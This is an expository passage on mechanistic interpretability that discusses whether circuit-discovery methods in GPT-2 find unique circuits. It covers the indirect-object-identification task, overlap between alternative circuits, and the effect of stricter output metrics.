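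This prediction tests the algorithm more directly than another score on the original templates. But it is evidence that the algorithm detects repeated names, not that the particular list of heads is correct. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

### Different circuits with the same score

Even with a stricter output metric, matching the model would not be enough to identify its mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a tiny model whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

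The output equals the input whether we set B to zero, set A to zero, or keep both. All three circuits therefore match the model exactly and get a perfect score on every output metric. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it leaves A and B tied and rules out the circuit that includes both.

Changing a single node does distinguish these circuits. If the input is 1 and A is set to 0, the model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails the same test when B is set to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model under every such change. Wang and colleagues use the same idea when they test a circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the model.

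Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for ties of this kind in GPT-2. Their search learns a probability of keeping each connection. It rewards circuits that do the task with few connections, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. Once it has found one circuit, R, they run it again with an extra penalty:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ s(e), summed over the connections e in R

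Here s(e) is the probability of keeping connection e and |E| is the number of connections in the model. The second search can still reuse a connection from R, but doing so incurs a penalty.

For IOI, the two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With everything else set to zero, both rank the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. They share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, or 4.1%. On eight other tests, covering grammar and Python docstrings, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

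The IOI overlap is about twice the 46 or so connections that random sets of those sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The shared part also seems to matter more than its size suggests, because removing the first circuit from the model leaves over 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%.

They then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, or 0.15% of those that appeared in any. They take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared ones choose the right name on over 90% of prompts by themselves. This suggests that the circuits differ less in what makes them work than in which connections they contain.

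Three of those 11 connections are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. The circuit gives it no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally to every earlier word. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so John's logit falls further and ends up below Mary's.

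If that explanation is correct, the three-connection circuit passes a two-name test by making both names less likely. It would presumably do very badly on a test over the whole vocabulary. Some of the ties that Chen and colleagues found may therefore reflect a lenient metric.

Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that a stricter metric reduces the variety of circuits. They ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with different random starts. When the search optimised only for the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When it minimised KL divergence from the full model, they overlapped by 34%. For docstrings, the overlap rose from 11% to 34%. The KL circuits were larger, but chance overlap at their size is under 1% for IOI and about 5% for docstrings, so size explains little of the rise. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to connections that preserve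 the rest of the output and have nothing to do with the task. Even so, two circuits that share only a third of their connections are still very different.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the usual graph, which gives about 10^1,900 possible circuits of 1,000 connections. If only one in 10^1,000 passed a test, more than 10^900 would still pass. Chen and colleagues prove that there are circuits that overlap little but give the same answers, assuming that the connections' contributions to the answer roughly add up. Under that assumption, many different circuits can reach nearly the same total, and small differences in the total don't change which of two names scores higher if the margin is large enough.

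The number of ties may also vary between prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Different circuits may still be the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that their 75 copying circuits were versions of one mechanism. Repeated searches on the same kind of words also gave different connections. Internal signals from prompts with common and rare words were interchangeable, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different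 circuits with different functions in these transformers.

Mahale's IOI circuits look less interchangeable. Even at sizes where the circuits were right about 95% of the time, one circuit's errors were almost no help in predicting which prompts another would get wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but comparing their individual errors would have distinguished them.
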